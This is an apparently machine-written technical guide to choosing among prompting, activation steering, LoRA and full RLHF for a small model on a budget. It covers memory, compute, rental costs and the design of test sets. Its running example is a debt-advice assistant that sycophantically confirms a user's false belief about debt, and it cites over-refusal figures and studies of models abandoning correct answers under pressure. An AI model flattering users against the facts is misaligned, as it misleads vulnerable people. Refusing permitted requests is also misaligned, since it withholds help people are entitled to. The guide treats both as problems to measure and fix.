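# Choosing between prompting, activation addition, LoRA and full RLHF for a small model on a limited budget

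## The four ways to change a small model's behaviour

A language model is a program that continues a passage of text by computing how likely each possible next piece is, picking one, appending it and repeating. Chat assistants run on such models. Small models, those with roughly 0.5 to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), can run on a single graphics processor (GPU). Many makers publish their small models with open weights, so anyone can download and alter them.

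A developer who has downloaded a small model and wants to change its behaviour has four common options. Prompting means writing an instruction for the model. Activation addition adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it runs. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small add-on to the model's weights. Full reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) retrains the whole model on human judgements of its answers. Prompting is the cheapest option and takes an afternoon of writing, while full RLHF is the most expensive and requires several large GPUs and a set of human comparisons.

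### Tokens, layers, weights and activations

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The technical report *Apertus* (2025), on a family of open Swiss models, equates 4,096 tokens with about 3,000 words. The smaller Apertus model is a good example because it has 8 billion parameters and a typical design.

Each token enters Apertus 8B as a vector of 4,096 numbers, which passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part. The attention part computes a "query" for the current token, compares it with a "key" for every token so far, and adds up those tokens' "values", weighted by how well each key matches the query. The feed-forward part then transforms the result separately for each token. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a probability for each of the 131,072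 tokens in the vocabulary.

For a whole answer the probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write this as

log Pr(y | x) = Σᵢ log Pr(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

where x is the input, y the answer and yᵢ its i-th token. To change a model's behaviour is to make good answers more probable and bad ones less so. The formula leaves two places to do it: the input x, and the machinery that computes Pr.

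A model computes its output using weights and activations. Weights are the numbers in the model's matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every user and every request. Activations are the vectors the model computes with those weights, and they differ for each token. In Apertus 8B, which has 32 layers, a 600-token message produces 600 × 32 = 19,200 layer outputs, each 4,096 numbers long. Most activations are discarded right after use, but the keys and values stay in memory, in the key-value cache, until the answer is finished.

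### Base and instruct models

The first stage of building a language model is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a body of text (15 trillion tokens for the first Apertus models). This produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question about writing to a creditor, it may well produce three more questions, as if it were continuing a list of frequently asked questions.

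To make an instruct model, which does what a user asks, developers train a pre-trained model to reproduce example answers. This is called supervised fine-tuning. Xiao and Zhu explain that only the tokens of the answer count towards the training error. Tens or hundreds of thousands of examples may be enough, or fewer if they are good, because the model learns most of what it knows in pre-training and the examples serve to activate that knowledge. Developers usually then train the model on preferences.

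A developer who starts with an open instruct model does not have to do this training. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for a current 8-billion-parameter model. The supervised stage used 3.7 million text conversations, as well as images and audio. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then used about one million sampled attempts. For preference training, the model wrote 12 answers to each of about 243,000 prompts, and a larger model scored them. This stage raised the average score on the team's development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8%. It ran on 24 nodes for under 12 hours, which at four GPUs a node is up to 1,150 GPU-hours, or 48 days on a single GPU of the same kind. A short final stage trained the model towards a published charter of values.

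The Apertus team also released the base model and the checkpoint after each training stage, so a developer could start from any of them. On a small budget, the finished instruct model is nearly always the right starting point. Starting from the base model would mean paying to repeat training the maker has already done, and prompting works far less well on a model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions.

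However, the model also comes with its maker's unwelcome choices. Xu and colleagues tested Apertus 1.5 8B on a hard set of requests that resemble harmful ones. It refused 3.6% of them after supervised fine-tuning and 81.5% after the alignment stages. Some of those requests deserve refusal, so not every refusal is a mistake, but over-refusal clearly increased. A developer should measure the model's existing behaviour before changing it.

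### Where each method acts

A prompt changes the model's input. The developer puts text before the user's message, such as "Correct the user politely when a claim is wrong", and the model's unchanged weights compute different activations from the longer input. The effect ends when the developer removes the text.

Activation addition changes the model's activations as it runs, without changing the input or the weights. At a chosen layer, the program that runs the model replaces each activation h with h + αv, where v is a steering vector fixed in advance and α is a number that sets the strength. For Apertus 8B, v would contain 4,096 numbers. A common way to find v is to run the model on texts that show the wanted behaviour and texts that show its opposite, then subtract the second group's average activations from the first's. The method rests on the hypothesis that models represent many concepts,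 roughly, as directions in the space of activations. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) relies only on a weak form of this hypothesis, in which the approximation holds often enough to be useful but not necessarily for every concept or every layer.

LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses W + XYᵀ. If W is m by n, X is m by r and Y is n by r, where the rank r is a small number the developer picks. Training adjusts only X and Y, which hold (m + n)r numbers instead of the mn in W. For example, the query matrix in Apertus 8B is 4,096 by 4,096 and holds 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, the two thin matrices hold 131,072 in total, 1/128 as many. The trained matrices together form an adapter, which is often 1–2% of the model's size (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large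 Models*). The developer can keep the adapter as a separate file and swap it in and out, or permanently add XYᵀ to W, after which the model runs as fast as it did before.

Full RLHF can change every weight in the model. It begins with preference pairs, each with two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these pairs to give any answer a score that predicts human preference. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to get higher scores. People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, which is Xiao and Zhu's main argument for using a reward model. In practice, the judge is often another language model rather than a person, as it was in the Apertus preference stage.

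### Which weights change, and by what signal

LoRA is a choice about which weights to train, and RLHF is a choice about what to train them on. Developers often ask which of the two to use, but the choices are separate, and any option for one can be combined with any option for the other.

| Training signal | Train every weight | Train only an adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | full supervised fine-tuning | supervised fine-tuning with LoRA |
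| Preference pairs, used directly | full DPO | DPO with LoRA |
| Scores from a reward model | full RLHF | RLHF with LoRA |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without first building a reward model. The combination in the bottom right cell has also been used in practice. In *Efficient RLHF* (2023), Santacroce, Lu and colleagues at Microsoft ran reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA on all its linear layers. They did not attempt training every weight because of its "extreme cost". *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) goes further by using adapters for the reward model as well as the model being trained.

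The training signal can matter a good deal even when the starting model is the same. Xu and colleagues trained one supervised checkpoint of Apertus 1.5 8B further in different ways and tested the results on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions whose fulfilment a program can check. The checkpoint scored 80.2. DPO on a fixed set of answers written by other models left it at 80.0. DPO on answers that the model wrote during training, with a judge picking the best and worst, raised it to 86.1, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks raised it to 85.8. The source of the preference pairs thus made a six-point difference between the two DPO runs, but using the model's own fresh answers takes more compute because the model must generate them. These results cover one model and one kind of skill, so the difference may not be the same on other tasks.

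The table has no row for prompting or activation addition because their usual forms involve no gradient training. But some researchers train vectors that replace a prompt, and others train the changes they make to activations, so the boundary isn't sharp. The four methods are popular combinations, but others exist.

### The four models in PPO

Classic RLHF uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimization, or PPO, and it keeps at least four models in memory during training:

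- The actor is the model under training, which writes the answers.
- The reference is a frozen copy of the actor as it was at the start, and it serves to hold the actor near its original behaviour.
- The reward model, also frozen by now, gives each finished answer its score.
- The critic estimates how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell whether an answer did better or worse than expected.

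*HetRL* (2025), a paper on training with mixed hardware, describes the steps in one training round. The actor generates answers to a batch of prompts. The reference computes the probability of each token in those answers under the original model, the reward model scores the answers, and the critic produces its estimates. The algorithm then updates the weights of the actor and the critic.

In the set-up of Santacroce and colleagues, the critic starts as a copy of the reward model, and all four models are the same size. Neither is required. Reward models are often smaller than the model they score, and some newer algorithms, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization), don't use a critic. Still, a developer who reads that a GPU "can train an 8-billion-parameter model" should ask whether the claim covers one model or four.

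### Eight criteria for comparing the methods

Ostermann and colleagues propose eight criteria for judging methods of adapting a model, and rate the methods on each. A plus means the literature commonly demonstrates the quality, and a minus means it systematically reports a limitation or drawback. A zero means the evidence is mixed, thin or heavily dependent on the task. The ratings below come from their appendix. For activation addition, the table uses the ratings they give to steering by differences between activations.

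| Criterion | Question it answers | Prompt | Activation addition | LoRA | Full fine-tuning and RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Is the effect stable across repeats and rewordings? | 0 | + | + | + |
| Generalization | Does it carry over to new settings? | 0 | 0 | + | + |
| Specificity | Does it leave other behaviour alone? | 0 | + | 0 | − |
| Compute efficiency | Is it cheap to set up and run? | + | + | + | − |
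| Data efficiency | Does it work with few examples? | + | + | 0 | − |
| Composability | Can several changes coexist? | + | 0 | + | − |
| Usability | Is it easy to apply and check? | + | 0 | − | − |
| Reversibility | Can one undo it cleanly? | + | + | + | − |

The team ran no experiments of its own. The ratings are its judgements based on other people's papers, and it describes them as "indicative rather than definitive". Some ratings are debatable. Activation addition has a plus for specificity, but one study behind that rating found a loss of 2–4% on a broad test of knowledge. LoRA has a plus for composability, but the team acknowledges in the main text that combining several adapters cleanly remains hard.

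The last column also combines the two choices that the previous table separates. RLHF needs many annotations because of its training signal. It is hard to undo only when it trains every weight, since an adapter trained by RLHF can be removed as easily as any other. Even for full training, the minus overstates the difficulty for a developer with an open model, who can keep the original file and reload it.

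For someone with a budget, compute is the least satisfactory of the eight criteria because it combines the compute used for training with the compute used for running the model. A prompt needs no training, but the model has to process its tokens on every request. The criteria are still a good checklist. Specificity and reliability are especially easy to forget when a change seems to work on the first ten examples.

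### The running example: a debt-advice assistant

A charity might run a chat assistant for people in debt that is polite and fluent but agrees too readily. If a user mistakenly writes that his debt will lapse if he ignores the court's letters, the assistant confirms this and helps him plan on that basis. Researchers call this habit sycophancy. The charity wants to remove it without making the assistant rude or unwilling to agree with users who are right.

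The assistant uses an instruct model with 8 billion parameters and the same shape as Apertus 8B: 32 layers, a hidden size (the length of the activation vectors) of 4,096, and 8 key-value heads of size 128. These heads are the parallel sets of keys and values in each layer, and determine how much memory each token in use takes. The charity owns one GPU with 24 GB of memory and can rent 80 GB GPUs by the hour.

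The model handles 300,000 requests a month. A typical request has 600 tokens from the user, about 440 words, and gets a 300-token answer, so each month the model reads 180 million user tokens and writes 90 million. Requests average about seven a minute, though real traffic will have peaks.

Before spending anything, the charity should find out whether the problem is the model's behaviour or its knowledge. If the model states the rule correctly when asked a neutral question but drops it when a user asserts the opposite, any of the four methods might help. If it does not know the rule, making it more willing to disagree will only make it correct users confidently and wrongly. This is a real risk with a model this small. Xu and colleagues found that Apertus 1.5 8B answered 15.2% of a set of short factual questions correctly, declined 13.3% and answered the remaining 71.5% falsely. Those questions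 were not about debt, and the charity's model may do better on that subject, but someone will have to supply any rule it lacks, most simply by writing it into the prompt.

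## Memory and compute needed for training

The charity's 24 GB GPU can run its 8-billion-parameter model, but training it can take many times more memory. A training job can't start unless the GPU has enough memory, and the compute it needs determines how long it takes and therefore how much a rented GPU costs. A developer can estimate both memory and compute with a few multiplications before renting a GPU.

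### Sixteen bytes for each trained parameter

Most open models store each weight in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so 8 billion weights take 16 GB. Running the model takes that much memory plus space for the key-value cache. Prompting and activation addition need little more, because they don't change the weights.

Training needs more memory and compute than running the model because it changes the weights in many small steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples, and the training program computes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the example answers. The program then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which gives how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The gradient usually takes another 2 bytes of memory per trained weight.

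The optimizer is the part of the program that uses the gradient to update the weights. The usual choice, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight: m, of its recent gradients, and v, of their squares. Leaving out small corrections, its update is

w ← w − η · m / √v

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Dividing by √v gives all weights steps of similar size even when their gradients differ greatly. Programs normally keep both averages in 32 bits, or 4 bytes each.

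They also keep a 32-bit copy of the weight itself, because 16 bits are too coarse for small updates. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a weight near 0.02 can only change in jumps of about 0.0001, so an update of 0.00001 would be lost to rounding. These updates add up in the 32-bit copy until they are large enough to change the 16-bit weight.

The total is 2 + 2 + 12 = 16 bytes per trained parameter. Full fine-tuning of the charity's model therefore needs 128 GB, eight times as much as running it. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a technical post from an AI company, lists the same components and estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many GPUs as running the model. Two 80 GB GPUs could hold the 128 GB, with 32 GB left for everything else. Storing the two running averages in 8 bits cuts the total to 10 bytes per parameter, but this model would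 still need 80 GB, all the memory on one rented GPU.

Full RLHF with PPO needs memory for four models. If each has 8 billion parameters, the actor and the critic need 128 GB each, and the frozen reference and reward models need 16 GB each. The total is 288 GB, which requires at least four 80 GB GPUs. RLHF with adapters needs far less memory.

### How LoRA and 4-bit storage reduce the total

A frozen weight takes only 2 bytes of memory because it needs no gradient or optimizer state. With LoRA, only the adapter weights take the full 16 bytes each.

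For each matrix, a rank-16 adapter holds 16 × (inputs + outputs) weights. In each layer of the charity's model, the query and output matrices have 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and the key and value matrices have 4,096 inputs and 1,024 outputs. If the feed-forward part has three matrices linking vectors of 4,096 and 14,336 numbers, as in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the inputs and outputs of all seven matrices add up to 81,920 per layer. Multiplying 81,920 × 16 × 32 layers gives 41.9 million trained weights. At 16 bytes each, they take 0.67 GB, which brings the whole job to about 17 GB.

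For comparison, Thinking Machines Lab counts 0.70 billion adapter weights for Llama 3.1 8B at rank 256, which scales down to 44 million at rank 16. An extra adapter on the model's final output matrix would explain the difference.

The frozen model now takes up almost all of the 17 GB. QLoRA shrinks it by storing each weight in 4 bits, as one of 16 levels, with one scale factor for each small block of weights. When a layer runs, the program converts its weights back to 16 bits and discards the converted copy afterward. The adapter stays at higher precision so that rounding doesn't erase its small updates.

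With the adapter, a 4-bit model with 8 billion weights and a vocabulary the size of Apertus's takes just under 7 GB. At half a byte each, the weights would take only 4 GB, but common implementations leave the input and output vocabulary matrices in 16 bits. Those matrices hold 1.07 billion weights and take 2.1 GB. The other 6.9 billion weights take 3.5 GB, and their scale factors take about 0.4 GB.

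A smaller model shows the same gap between theory and practice. In *AQLoRA* (2026), which proposes a faster variant of QLoRA, the 1.4-billion-parameter phi-1.5 took 2.64 GiB in 16 bits and 1.18 GiB in 4 bits (a GiB is 7% more than a GB), a saving of 55% rather than the 75% expected from the bit counts alone. Accuracy was nearly the same, averaging 74.69 for QLoRA and 74.80 for 16-bit LoRA over repeated runs. The conversion takes time at every layer, so a developer with enough memory for the 16-bit model has little reason to use QLoRA.

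The table gives the sums for the charity's model and for one with 1.5 billion parameters, all before activations.

| Job | 8 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 16 GB | 3 GB |
| LoRA, rank 16, 4-bit base (QLoRA) | about 7 GB | about 1.5 GB |
| LoRA, rank 16, 16-bit base | 17 GB | 3.3 GB |
| Full fine-tuning | 128 GB | 24 GB |
| Full PPO, four models of equal size | 288 GB | 54 GB |

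A 1.5-billion-parameter model can be trained in ways that the larger model can't. Full PPO fits on one rented 80 GB GPU. Full fine-tuning takes 24 GB, which would leave no room for activations on the charity's card, but 8-bit running averages cut the total to 15 GB, which makes it feasible.

### What activations add

To compute the gradient of a weight matrix, the training program needs the vectors that went into that matrix, so it has to keep activations that it would discard if it were only running the model. For a model of this shape, a standard implementation keeps about 84,000 numbers per token in each layer, two thirds of them from the feed-forward part. At 2 bytes each over 32 layers, that is 5.4 MB per token. A typical 900-token conversation at the charity needs 4.8 GB, and a batch of four needs 19 GB.

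LoRA does little to reduce activation memory, because its adapters sit beside the frozen matrices and need the same input vectors to compute their gradients. Activations can therefore become the largest use of memory in LoRA training. *Focusing on What Matters* (2025), a paper on models that control robots, reports memory for LoRA training on eight 80 GB GPUs. Its model, Oat-VLA, used an average of 40.7 GiB per GPU with 16 samples on each, 55.8 GiB with 32 and 70.9 GiB with 48. Each 16 extra samples added 15.1 GiB, so by extrapolation about 26 GiB didn't depend on the batch size, and the samples took up nearly two thirds of the memory at the largest batch size.

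A developer short of memory can reduce the batch size and use gradient accumulation to compensate. The program processes one example at a time, adds up the gradients and updates the weights only after, say, 16 examples. The update is essentially the same as for a batch of 16, but memory holds only one example's activations at a time.

Shorter sequences help in the same way. Oat-VLA represents each camera image with fewer tokens than OpenVLA, the 7-billion-parameter model it builds on. With 16 samples per GPU, OpenVLA used 68.0 GiB of memory and Oat-VLA used 40.7 GiB. The equivalent for a text model is cutting old turns and boilerplate from the training conversations.

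Gradient checkpointing saves the most memory. For each layer, the program stores only the input vector, which is 4,096 numbers per token instead of 84,000, and recomputes the rest when the backward pass reaches that layer. For a 900-token conversation, this reduces the total from 4.8 GB to 0.39 GB, with 0.24 GB for the stored vectors and 0.15 GB for the layer being recomputed. Recomputing adds roughly one extra forward pass.

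Checkpointing the layers does not reduce the memory needed for the model's final output. For every token, the model computes a score for each vocabulary entry, and 131,072 scores in 32 bits take half a megabyte. Their gradients take the same amount, so 900 tokens need 0.9 GB in total. The charity's LoRA run would need about 18 GB, plus perhaps 1 GB for the GPU's software, so it fits on the 24 GB card. With conversations of 4,096 tokens, the activations and output scores would take about 6 GB, and the run would be at or over the card's limit. QLoRA would reduce that run to about 13 GB.

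Training usually takes more memory than the combined size of the weights, adapter and optimizer state. *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (2025) measured adapter training for Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba, on an RTX 4060, a consumer card with 8 GB. Peak memory was 6.2 GB with one example at a time and 8.1 GB with two, at least twice that combined size. The calculated figure is therefore best treated as a minimum, and trying the longest example in the training set before a long run can help check whether the run will fit.

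### Operations per token

Training compute depends on the number of parameters N and the number of tokens. The forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, because it performs one multiplication and one addition for each weight.

The backward pass does two jobs at each matrix. If the forward pass computed y = Wx, the program has the gradient of the loss with respect to y, written ȳ, and needs

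x̄ = Wᵀȳ, which passes the error back to the layer before, and

W̄ = ȳxᵀ, which is the gradient used to update W.

For a model with N parameters, the forward pass takes 2N operations per token. The backward pass requires two multiplications for each one in the forward pass, each the same size, so it takes 4N operations and a full training step takes 6N. This count leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which can take considerable compute for long texts.

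LoRA freezes W, so the program doesn't compute W̄. It still computes x̄, because the error signal has to reach the adapters in earlier layers. The frozen weights require 4N operations per token, and the adapter requires 6 for each of its weights. For the charity's model, that is 32.3 billion operations per token instead of 48 billion, or 67%. Thinking Machines Lab derives the same result, "slightly more than ⅔", and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Lab's experiments, repeats it as "only ~67% of the compute".

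Gradient checkpointing narrows the relative difference in compute between full fine-tuning and LoRA. It repeats the forward pass, which adds 2N to both methods. Full fine-tuning then takes 8N and LoRA takes 6N, so LoRA needs three quarters as much compute.

He, Ye and colleagues (2026) write in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* that LoRA adds operations in both training and use, and that its real benefit is smaller optimizer memory. They are right about the forward pass, where the adapter is extra work. In the backward pass, however, skipping W̄ saves 2N operations, while the charity's whole adapter adds only about N/30, so the two-thirds count is arithmetically correct. Their warning that the overhead is especially noticeable on a single GPU concerns time, not the number of operations, and measurements support it.

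### Measured speed

Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, timed the forward and backward passes of three small models on an A100, a data-centre GPU, with four sequences in each batch. LoRA was slower than full fine-tuning on all three. The table gives the combined time of the two passes for sequences of 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Extra time with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
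| GPT-2 medium (345 million) | 107 ms | 139 ms | 30% |
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion) | 205 ms | 229 ms | 11% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 343 ms | 437 ms | 28% |

With 512-token sequences, the extra time ranged from 26% to 47%. Ko attributes this to GPUs being good at one large multiplication at a time, whereas LoRA adds two thin ones beside each large one. The GPU runs these in sequence, and each has a fixed start-up time, however little arithmetic it involves. That start-up time should matter less with larger models and longer sequences. The effect begins to show in TinyLlama's backward pass at 1,024 tokens, where LoRA took 131 ms and full fine-tuning took 134 ms.

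These timings somewhat understate LoRA's relative speed. They leave out the optimizer's update, which takes longer when every weight changes, and they use the same batch size for both methods, even though LoRA's lower memory use would allow a larger one.

Ko compared LoRA with PaCA at 7 billion parameters, but did not time full fine-tuning at that size. PaCA trains selected columns of the existing matrices, so it adds no multiplications to the forward pass. On Llama 2 7B, LoRA took 7 hours 17 minutes and PaCA took 6 hours 4 minutes, with the same number of trained weights and almost the same benchmark score. LoRA's adapters therefore still seem to add overhead at this size, perhaps a sixth of the running time.

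In other measurements at this size, LoRA was 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as full fine-tuning, slightly less than the factor of 1.5 expected from the operation count. In *Focusing on What Matters*, LoRA processed 225 samples per second on eight H100s when training OpenVLA, and full fine-tuning processed 157. For Oat-VLA, with equal batches, the figures were 353 and 269. The two set-ups also divided the model among the GPUs differently, so LoRA may not account for the whole difference in speed.

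LoRA can't be expected to save training time on models under about 2 billion parameters. It probably does save time on an 8-billion-parameter model, but full fine-tuning of a model that size won't fit on a single 24 GB GPU anyway.

A saving in time per step carries over fully to the whole run only if both methods need the same number of steps. Thinking Machines Lab found that they do on typical fine-tuning datasets, if the developer sets LoRA up well. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on logic puzzles that became harder each time the model mastered a level, and recorded how much training it took to reach a set level. LoRA's extra steps used up most of its compute saving per step. By the 6N and 4N counts, LoRA at rank 8 needed 1.56 times as many steps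 as full fine-tuning and 0.95 times the compute. At rank 64 it needed 1.13 times the steps and 0.85 times the compute.

The rank-8 LoRA run did worst early on, using 8.0 million trillion operations to reach the first level in the comparison, against 4.3 million trillion for full fine-tuning. It only caught up later, so a developer planning a short run might save no compute. But the comparison had one run per setting on a very small model, and all three runs used the same learning rate and batches of 768 examples. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works best with about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning and handles large batches less well, so a better-tuned adapter might have needed fewer steps.

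### The price of one run

Suppose the charity trains on 10 million tokens, which is about 11,000 conversations of typical length, or 3,700 conversations used three times each. LoRA needs 4 × 8 billion × 10 million = 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and full fine-tuning needs 4.8 × 10¹⁷.

Converting operations to hours requires assuming a level of utilisation, the share of a GPU's rated speed that a job achieves. The A100 is rated at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Ko's timings at 1,024 tokens imply that the two larger models reached roughly 35–42% of this speed with full fine-tuning and 18–25% with LoRA. At 25% utilisation, the charity's LoRA run takes 68 minutes on one A100. At 35%, full fine-tuning takes 73 minutes of GPU time, spread over at least two GPUs.

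Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing*, the price page of a GPU rental company, listed an 80 GB A100 at $2.09 to $2.19 an hour in November 2026, and the faster H100 at $2.89 to $4.39. Runpod's Community Cloud offered A100s from $1.19. At $2.09 an hour, the LoRA run costs $2.38 and the full fine-tuning run $2.55. The costs are close because full fine-tuning makes better use of the GPU, although splitting the model over two GPUs would reduce that advantage.

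The choice of provider can matter more than the choice of method. *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (Laurent, 2026) lists a machine with eight H100s at $55.04 an hour on Amazon Web Services and $88.49 on Google Cloud in September 2026. That is $6.88 and $11.06 per GPU, but the charity would have to pay for all eight.

Hosted services manage the GPUs and charge by the token instead. Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* listed LoRA training for Qwen3-8B at $0.44 per million tokens in November 2026. The newer Qwen3.5-4B cost more, at $0.737, despite being smaller, and Qwen3.5-9B cost $1.463. Morph's *Fireworks AI Pricing* (2026) listed Fireworks AI's July rates for models of up to 16 billion parameters as $0.50 per million tokens for supervised LoRA and $1.00 for either DPO with LoRA or full supervised fine-tuning. Fireworks AI charges developers who write their own training loop by the GPU-hour,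 starting at $8.00.

| Training on 10 million tokens | Rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 8B model, A100 from Runpod | $2.09 an hour | $2.38 |
| Full fine-tuning, 8B model, two A100s from Runpod | $2.09 per GPU-hour | $2.55 |
| LoRA, Qwen3-8B, Thinking Machines Lab | $0.44 per million tokens | $4.40 |
| LoRA, Qwen3.5-9B, Thinking Machines Lab | $1.463 per million tokens | $14.63 |
| LoRA, Fireworks AI rate from Morph | $0.50 per million tokens | $5.00 |
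| Full fine-tuning, Fireworks AI rate from Morph | $1.00 per million tokens | $10.00 |

Hosted training can cost more than the price of the training tokens. Together AI also charges for the tokens in validation data, the examples set aside to check progress, and bills separately by the minute for hosting the finished model on a dedicated endpoint. A service can also withdraw a model, as Thinking Machines Lab did with Llama 3.1 8B in June 2026. Keeping the training data and settings in a form that works elsewhere makes it easier to repeat a run if that happens.

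The charity could also train on its own card, but renting a GPU for under $3 is easier. Popular 24 GB cards have a quarter to half of the A100's rated speed, and the run would need gradient checkpointing, so it would take roughly three to eight hours. The electricity would cost little, but the assistant would be offline during training because the card can't hold both the running model and the training job.

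### Sweeps, repeats and failed runs

Few developers get a good result from the first run. Some runs crash, often because one unusually long conversation exceeds the memory, and others finish but used badly formatted data. Most of the remaining runs are part of a sweep, in which the developer trains the same model several times with different settings and keeps the best version.

The learning rate is the setting most worth sweeping. In more than 3,000 experiments, He and colleagues found LoRA and its variants far more sensitive to the learning rate than to other settings. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate hardly depends on the adapter's rank, so a developer can try a few learning rates at one rank instead of every combination of the two.

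Shorter trial runs save money but can lead to the wrong learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab found preliminary evidence that the best LoRA learning rate is about 15 times that of full fine-tuning in runs of under about 100 steps, and about 10 times in longer ones. With 16 conversations per step, the charity's full run has about 700 steps and a trial on a tenth of the data has 70. A rate chosen from the trial might therefore be about 50% too high for the full run.

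The best setting also needs repeating with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the order of the data and the adapter's starting values. In *AQLoRA*, the new method beat QLoRA by 1.1 points with one seed but by only 0.3 over three seeds, because QLoRA's first seed was its worst.

A modest plan for the charity would be eight runs: one that fails, one at each of five learning rates, and two repeats of the best. Training time for these would cost $19 on a rented A100, or about $27 if each run also needs half an hour of GPU time to download the model and test the result. The same eight runs would cost $35 on the hosted Qwen3-8B and $117 on Qwen3.5-9B.

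Adapters allow a further saving because several can train at once on a single copy of the frozen model. *PLoRA* (2025) packs LoRA jobs together like this. On A10 GPUs, which have 24 GB like the charity's card, it raised total throughput by a factor of 2.56 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 5.94 for a 3-billion one, compared with giving each job the fewest GPUs it could run on. With a 4-bit base, which leaves room for more adapters, throughput for the 7-billion model was 4.72 times that of ordinary QLoRA. Full fine-tuning runs can't share a model because each one changes all the weights.

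Full fine-tuning sweeps also take more storage than LoRA sweeps. Each finished 8-billion-parameter model is 16 GB, while a rank-16 adapter is 84 MB. At Runpod's $0.07 per GB a month, keeping eight full models costs $9 a month and keeping eight adapters costs about five cents.

Reinforcement learning takes longer than supervised training because the model has to generate answers as it trains. In *LoRA-PAR* (2025), one pass through a set of school maths problems on a single 48 GB GPU took under an hour with supervised training and about 13 hours with reinforcement learning. At that speed, a sweep of eight reinforcement learning runs would occupy the GPU for more than four days.

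## Test cases, training examples and labels

The charity could train an adapter on a rented GPU for a few dollars, but the data usually costs more. Every method, even prompting, needs a test set to show whether it worked. Most methods also need examples or labels, which someone has to write, buy or generate.

### Three kinds of test case

A test set is a fixed collection of requests with a rule for grading each answer. The developer must not use its cases to write the prompt, build the steering vector or train the model. In *Painless Activation Steering*, Cui and Chen (2025) split each dataset 3:1:1. They built steering vectors from the largest part, chose the settings on the second and reported results only on the third. Prompt wordings should also be chosen on separate data, because a developer who tries 20 wordings on the test set and keeps the best will overestimate how well it works.

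In the charity's main cases, the user makes a false claim, such as that his debt will lapse if he ignores the court's letters. Each needs a matched case in which the user is right, because otherwise a model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score. In the match for the debt case, the user would write that the debt won't lapse and ask what to do next. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) pairs arithmetic claims in the same way. The user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, or that it is 6, and the grading separates genuine agreement from sycophancy and correct disagreement from incorrect disagreement.

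The charity should report the two failure rates separately. *FIGS* (2026) criticises the benchmark SycEval for combining different kinds of change. SycEval challenges a model's answer and counts any switch between right and wrong as sycophancy, even when the model corrects a mistake after a valid objection.

The wording of the claims should vary too. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. SycEval varies the pressure in steps, from plain contradiction to a claim of expertise, a justification and finally a made-up citation. In a charity's test cases, the user might mention a friend who is a solicitor.

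The third group contains ordinary requests, such as drafting a letter to a creditor, to show whether the model has lost ability. When Cui and Chen steered models against sycophancy, accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by 21 percentage points on average. Very high steering strengths caused the drop, but a test set containing only false claims would not have shown it.

### How many cases to use

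A failure rate of 40% is a plausible starting point. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three finished open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on maths and medical questions. Under pressure from a user, the models gave up correct answers 43% to 68% of the time.

Suppose a change reduces the charity's rate from 40% to 30%. Each answer passes or fails, so the number of failures in n independent cases follows a binomial distribution. An approximate 95% interval for a measured rate p is

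p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 cases, this gives 30–50% for the old version and 21–39% for the new one. For the difference between two versions, the interval is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n)

With 100 cases for each version, the difference is 10 ± 13 points, which is compatible with no improvement. With 173 cases, the margin shrinks to 10 points, but about half the time chance will make the measured difference smaller than the true one, and so within the margin. The charity needs about 350 cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

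Running both versions on the same test cases can reduce the number needed, because differences in difficulty between cases cancel out. If the new version fixes 15% of the cases and breaks 5%, about 150 cases are enough.

These calculations assume independent cases, but rewordings of the same mistaken belief are correlated. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) found that failures were concentrated in a few families of misconceptions. A standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per belief and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.2, ten versions of each of 35 beliefs are equivalent to only 125 independent cases. Covering more beliefs with fewer versions of each is better, and all versions of a belief should be kept together in either the training data or the test data.

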